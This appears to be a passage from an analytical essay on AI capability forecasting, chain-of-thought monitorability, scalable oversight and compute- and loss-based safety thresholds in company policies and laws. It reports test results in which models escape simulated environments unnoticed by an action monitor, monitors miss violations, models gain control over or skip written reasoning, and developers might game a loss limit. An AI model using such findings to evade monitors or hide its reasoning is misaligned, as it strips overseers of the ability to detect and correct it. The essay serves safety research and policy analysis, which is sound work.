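| Logarithm of the odds | −4.1 | −1.7 | 0.4 |

The climb may have been fairly steady in log odds, which rose by 2.4 and then by 2.1, even though the percentages suggest a sudden takeoff. A straight line through the first two models' log odds would have predicted 68% for Astra, much nearer the true figure than the roughly 30% predicted by a line through their percentages. But with only three models, and no reason to think they were evenly spaced, the apparent steadiness may be luck.

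The latest step was larger for reasoning without written work. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's estimate that GPT-6 Astra, reasoning this way, can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. The increase is 2.7 doublings, which would take about nine months at the recent pace of METR's time horizon, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

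A change in design may be part of the explanation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss are reliably more capable without written reasoning. The post also mentions press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal activity through the same layers several times before producing a token and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. If the reports are right, a forecast from loss alone would have been too low for the same reason that loss failed to predict the gains from reinforcement learning.

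*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) isolates this factor by varying the number of loops in two Ouro models. Monitorability changed on some of the paper's eight tasks, and the changes from four to eight loops did not correlate significantly with changes in the models' success rate or in the length of their reasoning. Developers can add only whole loops, just as they can add only whole layers.

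AISI also directly measured how often models evade a monitor. It told models to leave weakly protected simulated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The newest model in the study, which AISI did not identify, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. The rise is therefore steep but uneven, and monitors remain useful against misbehaviour that requires complex actions.

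### Forecasts and reversals

Some of this decline was foreseen. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used a literature review and 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change, and they expected its foundations to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they tracked had weakened, some faster than they had anticipated. This supports the gradual view, because people identified the danger in advance and then watched it develop.

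In earlier models, OpenAI found that control over written reasoning increased with model size but decreased with longer reasoning and additional training. A developer might therefore have expected reinforcement learning to keep such control in check. By November, however, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can increase it.

The other reversal comes from a simulated security test, described by Exame, in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Plausible justifications for the actions may have persuaded it, but OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records it is based on. In other tests, the reasoning still helped. A single unexplained comparison should not overturn the earlier finding, but it does mean that developers have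 to check again, for each pair of models, whether the reasoning helps.

A low score on such a test can also understate a model's ability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) finds that success on many of these control tasks depends strongly on whether a model can depart from its usual opening words. A model may therefore score badly out of habit rather than inability, in which case a minor change in training could raise its score a great deal. The same study finds no consistent link, across models, between a model's control over its reasoning and how easily a monitor can read that reasoning. Rising control is still a reason to worry about monitoring, but it does not directly measure whether monitoring is failing.

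Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats readable reasoning as a training goal, and reports that this substantially restored monitorability in models where researchers had deliberately damaged it. It also improved monitors' predictions about undamaged models on three safety benchmarks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) concludes that training with flawed rewards reduces monitorability. The trend in monitorability therefore depends on what developers do, and AISI sees no sign that it will reverse unless they work to improve it.

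### When the overseer is the weaker model

People will eventually need to check systems that are more capable than the checkers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how this gets harder as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other to detect it: the party game Mafia, debates, finding flaws hidden in code, and a war simulation. They rated players with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating at the game is d points higher than its opponent's, it wins with probability

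1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. The win rate again follows the logistic curve, so another 100 points of disadvantage can lower it by at most about 14 percentage points.

The researchers then related each model's rating at the game to its general ability. Their fitted curves are flat for models too weak to play, rise in a straight line, and level off where more ability no longer helps. These curves suggest that oversight gets worse steadily, but they are only moderately strong evidence for this. A straight line with flat ends would smooth over any jump between two models, and the players deceived because the game required it.

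The same work examines bootstrapping, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two models are equally capable, and this advantage shrinks by one point for each point the other model is stronger. The goal is to oversee a model 400 points stronger.

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each step succeeds | 50% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
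| Chance that every step succeeds | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each check more reliable but add more checks that can fail. In this example, the best plan has two steps and still fails 42% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of about 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for hidden flaws in code and 9% for the war game. Although these figures come from a gradual model, they weaken the hope that a series of intermediate systems will be enough. But they depend heavily on the task, and developers can choose oversight methods that favour the overseer.

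One way to maintain oversight as models improve is to improve the monitor too. The study of flawed rewards compared two monitors on the same written reasoning. Each monitor's score was the share of positive cases it flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases it left alone, so tossing a coin would earn 0.25. On one of the study's two measures, the average score at the end of training was 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.05 for the older GPT-4.1 mini. The stronger monitor did better, but both scored below chance. Kaplan also believes that monitors can keep tracking specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations, if their ability grows in proportion to the model's. However, in the test of a strong monitor from the same family, the monitor missed half the violations.

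Oversight can fail at points other than the monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into five successive conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each so that developers can find the first one that fails. As with tasks that need every step to work, a moderate decline in each condition can make monitoring fail in most cases. If each condition holds independently in 95% of cases, monitoring works in 77% of them, but if each holds in only 75%, monitoring works in 24%.

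### Slopes, cliffs and both

The findings divide according to what the researchers varied and how they plotted it.

| Finding | Shape | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment scores of four Anthropic models | Slope, improving with size | Unreliable if models recognise the tests |
| Weaker overseers in games of deception | Slope | The gap in ability between the two models |
| Agents exploiting a flawed reward | Cliff, across network sizes | The exploit's value, for anyone who knew of it |
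| Reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse | Reversal in one test | None known |
| Narrow harmful training that spreads | Both: sudden within a run, after gradual pressure or visible cheating | Size of the gradients, or rate of cheating |
| Control over written reasoning | Both: steep in percentages, steady in log-odds | Earlier models, on the right scale |
| Solving problems without written work | Both: follows loss, with a large latest step | Loss, but not changes of architecture |

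Sudden changes occur mostly in behaviour, when a model switches strategies, while the abilities that make a strategy worthwhile or detectable mostly change gradually. This favours measuring the abilities, since there may be little left to forecast once the behaviour changes. But OpenAI's Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of both tests and training. If he is right, developers will have to track these gradual changes with increasingly unreliable methods, which limits how useful the gradual view can be.

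## Capability thresholds in company policies and laws

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a policy or law requires some action. Setting one doesn't imply that ability jumps at that level. A developer either releases a model or holds it back, so a rule about releases needs a cutoff even if the danger grows gradually. Drink-driving laws work the same way. The risk of a crash rises steadily with the alcohol in a driver's blood, but the police need a specific limit they can enforce.

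However, the obligation does jump: a model just under the line can escape duties that apply in full to one just over it. Developers therefore have a reason to stay just under the line and to dispute any measurement close to it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced this problem when trying to define which uses of computing power count as improving AI, so that a law or agreement could restrict them. They thought the boundary was too fuzzy to define exactly, so they looked for a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. They preferred restricting some harmless work to missing work that speeds up AI.

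Current rules and proposals set thresholds based on what a model can do, how much computation its training took, or how well it predicts text. Anyone who sets such a threshold assumes that the measured quantity rises with the danger and that someone can measure it in time.

### Dangerous-capability levels

The safety frameworks of the large AI companies set the thresholds most closely tied to harm. They name abilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping someone with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies test for these abilities. If a new model scores consistently lower than one they have already judged safe, they can usually stop testing. Otherwise, they check whether the model can supply bottleneck skills, which attackers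 need but usually lack, such as laboratory technique. If it can supply all of them, the companies may have novices attempt a simulated version of the attack with and without the model, to measure how much it helps.

The first of these tests relies on the gradual view, because it assumes that a model with lower general scores has no dangerous skill that the earlier model lacked. The Frontier Model Forum recognises an exception for qualitatively new abilities, such as operating a computer, which may need their own assessment even if the model scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

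The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, and must then plan security and deployment measures.

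Anthropic has changed its approach the most. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, or if stronger safeguards were in place. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop training automatically when safeguards are not ready. Anthropic explained that models had come close to a threshold several times, and no one could tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out nor demonstrate a high risk.

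The other reason was competition. Kaplan argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The new policy requires regular risk reports and lets senior leaders and the board veto big advances, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as a plan of action and not a set of commitments.

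Ambiguous results near a threshold are to be expected if capabilities grow gradually and tests are imprecise. Such results are a good reason to act earlier but do little to justify abandoning the threshold. TuttoTech mentions the worry that, under a flexible policy, risk could keep growing without ever setting off an alarm.

### How far is far enough?

Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every T months, that developers test for it every h months, and that a response takes them r months. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alarm level at one test. The next test comes h months later, and the response is complete r months after that. By then the ability has grown by a factor of 2^((h + r)/T). If D is the dangerous level, and a test can understate the ability by a factor of m, the alarm level can be no higher than

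A = D / (m × 2^((h + r)/T))

This is Kulveit's tripwire rule on a logarithmic scale, with a speed limit of one doubling every T months.

Suppose the ability doubles every four months, tests run every three months, and a response takes one month. An ability just below the alarm level at one test will have doubled by the time the response to the next test is complete, so the alarm must be set at half the dangerous level. If the test can be off by a factor of two, the alarm must be set at a quarter of that level. The table keeps the same schedule and varies only the trend. All figures are illustrative.

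| Ability doubles every | Highest safe alarm level, exact test | Highest safe alarm level, twofold error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% of the dangerous level | 35% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| 2 months | 25% | 13% |
| 1 month | 6% | 3% |

A warning threshold set at half the dangerous level gives four months' notice if the ability doubles every four months, but only two months' notice if it doubles every two. A margin that was once adequate can therefore become too small if progress speeds up.

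Speed-ups are also hard to notice in time. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic's capability scores, a doubling time of four months would fall to 2.1 months. Even with an accurate test, if the alarm were still set at 50% of the dangerous level, the ability could reach almost 1.9 times that level before the response was complete. Kinniment and colleagues found that measurement is getting harder, so m may be growing while T shrinks.

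The formula requires a scale with a natural zero, so that "half" a score has a meaning. Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so a margin on it would have to be a number of points rather than a fraction. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best models gain about 4.7 points in four months. Nobody knows which score is dangerous, but the alarm would have to be set about 4.7 points below it, or nearly 8 points below it if a measured score can be 3 points too low.

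A safety margin does not help against a true jump in capability. If an ability goes from 1% of the dangerous level to 100% in a single step, alarms set at 50%, 25% and 3% all go off only once the model is dangerous. An alarm at 0.5% would go off before the jump, but it would also go off for harmless models, and it would give no warning of a jump that started below 0.5%. Testing every finished model before anyone uses it could still catch a jump in time, if the test detects the ability and the model cannot do serious harm during training or testing. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own argument is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

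### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates these difficulties. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it by making as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

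Readers pointed out that the definition in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could refer either to the pace of progress in capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. The two can differ greatly, as the gap between employees' estimates of their own speed-up and METR's estimate for the whole company showed.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of 2 by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice only because the policy attaches obligations to one side of the threshold.

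On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A week earlier, the company had admitted that it had once recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so counting expected progress works like a safety margin. Outsiders cannot check the size of this margin because Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. METR saw the redacted evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

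Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and carry out systematic alignment assessments. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

### Training compute

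Laws mostly rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a much less direct indicator of harm. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

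California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Neither law prohibits the release of a model because it exceeds the threshold. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

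Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test and no harm has occurred. This is its main advantage. But more compute makes a model more dangerous only if it makes the model more capable, and the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were written on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to methods such as reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, but finds that compute rules still have advantages that many alternatives lack.

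As training methods improve, more models with a given ability fall below a fixed compute threshold. If, for illustration, the compute needed for that ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25. That is far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, IT之家 reports. These included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and a few models took far fewer operations. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

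McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls a mistake. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. A lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but it would also cover weaker models from less efficient developers, and legislators would have to keep lowering it.

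California may add other kinds of rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes an expert panel's recommendations, which include emergency shutdown powers, independent audits, and possible limits on using AI to design AI. The panel also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the margin formula, this would reduce the response time r by 13 days. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 8% in that time.

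### A limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would set limits on log-perplexity, the loss on text a model did not train on. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed value until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a value or a date for the first limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the approach in a later OpenAI statement. They would use loss together with other evaluations, and they want the test for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability.

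Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different test data and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out gains made outside pretraining. Its floor is also unknown, which makes a safety margin hard to choose, since a gap of 0.02 might be generous at one point on the scale and dangerously small at another.

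He favours loss anyway because he believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. A test for dangerous abilities covers only those that someone has thought of, whereas a limit on loss would also hold back some that nobody expects. Loss also reflects improvements in training algorithms, while compute does not. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute for this reason. However, California's compute threshold counts reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

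Kaplan objects that a limit on loss could restrict the wrong models. IT之家 explains that GPT-4.5 would reach such a limit before o3, although o3 is more capable. He also expects companies to manipulate the loss figure once it matters to them. His most serious objection is that the limit might make training riskier, because companies that cannot improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking and wider misalignment.

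In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text. A developer could also do this more subtly. If one token in a thousand is a particular rare symbol, and the developer makes the model give it a probability of e^−100, the loss on that token is 100, which adds about 0.1 to the average. This is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users would hardly notice the change. Auditors could catch such tricks by inspecting the training data and algorithms, but Larsen and colleagues think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

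A limit could also create the sudden change it is supposed to prevent. If research continues while the limit holds, companies accumulate better methods that they are not using. Suppose the limit bars models with a loss below 0.70, and new methods would have lowered the loss by 0.01 a month. When the limit ends after ten months, the next model could go straight to 0.60 without anyone having studied the models in between. Lorica mentions a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies would spend the wait finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues respond that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. They would reduce it by also restricting research on pretraining algorithms, and they point out that developers could lift the limit gradually.

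Despite these flaws, Larsen and colleagues would welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. It would slow progress somewhat, and companies could amend a concrete standard once they had agreed on one. They see its incompleteness as a problem only if the limit displaces something better. But they think it plausible that further training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too.

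The problem of comparison looks solvable. According to thezvi, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It used OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer, so the result is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Companies with different tokenizers could report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens.

Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and audits by outsiders based inside the companies. He would also make developers wait before they use a new frontier model internally to build its successor. These measures cover more of the danger than loss does, but a single number is much easier to agree on, because each additional measure gives companies something else to dispute. Using loss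 as one limit among several seems better than using it alone or waiting for a perfect set of measures.

### What each view asks of a rule

Someone who expects capability thresholds has little use for an alarm that depends on a trend, because the decisive ability may appear with no trend before it. They would want limits that apply before training, so they would see some value in compute and loss as measures, even though both are crude. They would also put the burden of proof on the developer. But such a limit protects people only if it is below the real threshold, and someone who thinks less capable systems reveal little about more capable ones has no good way to locate that threshold.

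Someone who expects gradual change would prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly and often, and to tighten safeguards step by step as the scores rise. Anthropic's newer policy is closer to this approach than its old one. However, the approach can fail without anyone noticing if each increase is small enough to excuse and nobody has decided in advance when to stop. People who expect gradual change therefore also need fixed thresholds, even though they don't believe anything changes abruptly at those points.

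The gradual and threshold views would disagree most about what should allow a developer to go beyond a capability limit. OpenAI's proposal requires evidence that safeguards are sufficient before a developer passes each limit, and most of that evidence would have to come from models that have not passed it. On the gradual view, this evidence is informative if the next step is small, but on the threshold view it may be worthless if that step crosses a point where the model changes abruptly.

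The two sides could still agree on many of the rules. Both have reasons to want frequent tests, fast reporting, and a delay before a new model helps build the next one, and both need measurements from people who do not depend on the company being measured. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. California's panel suggests that state officials could assign the evaluations instead of letting each company choose its own auditor.
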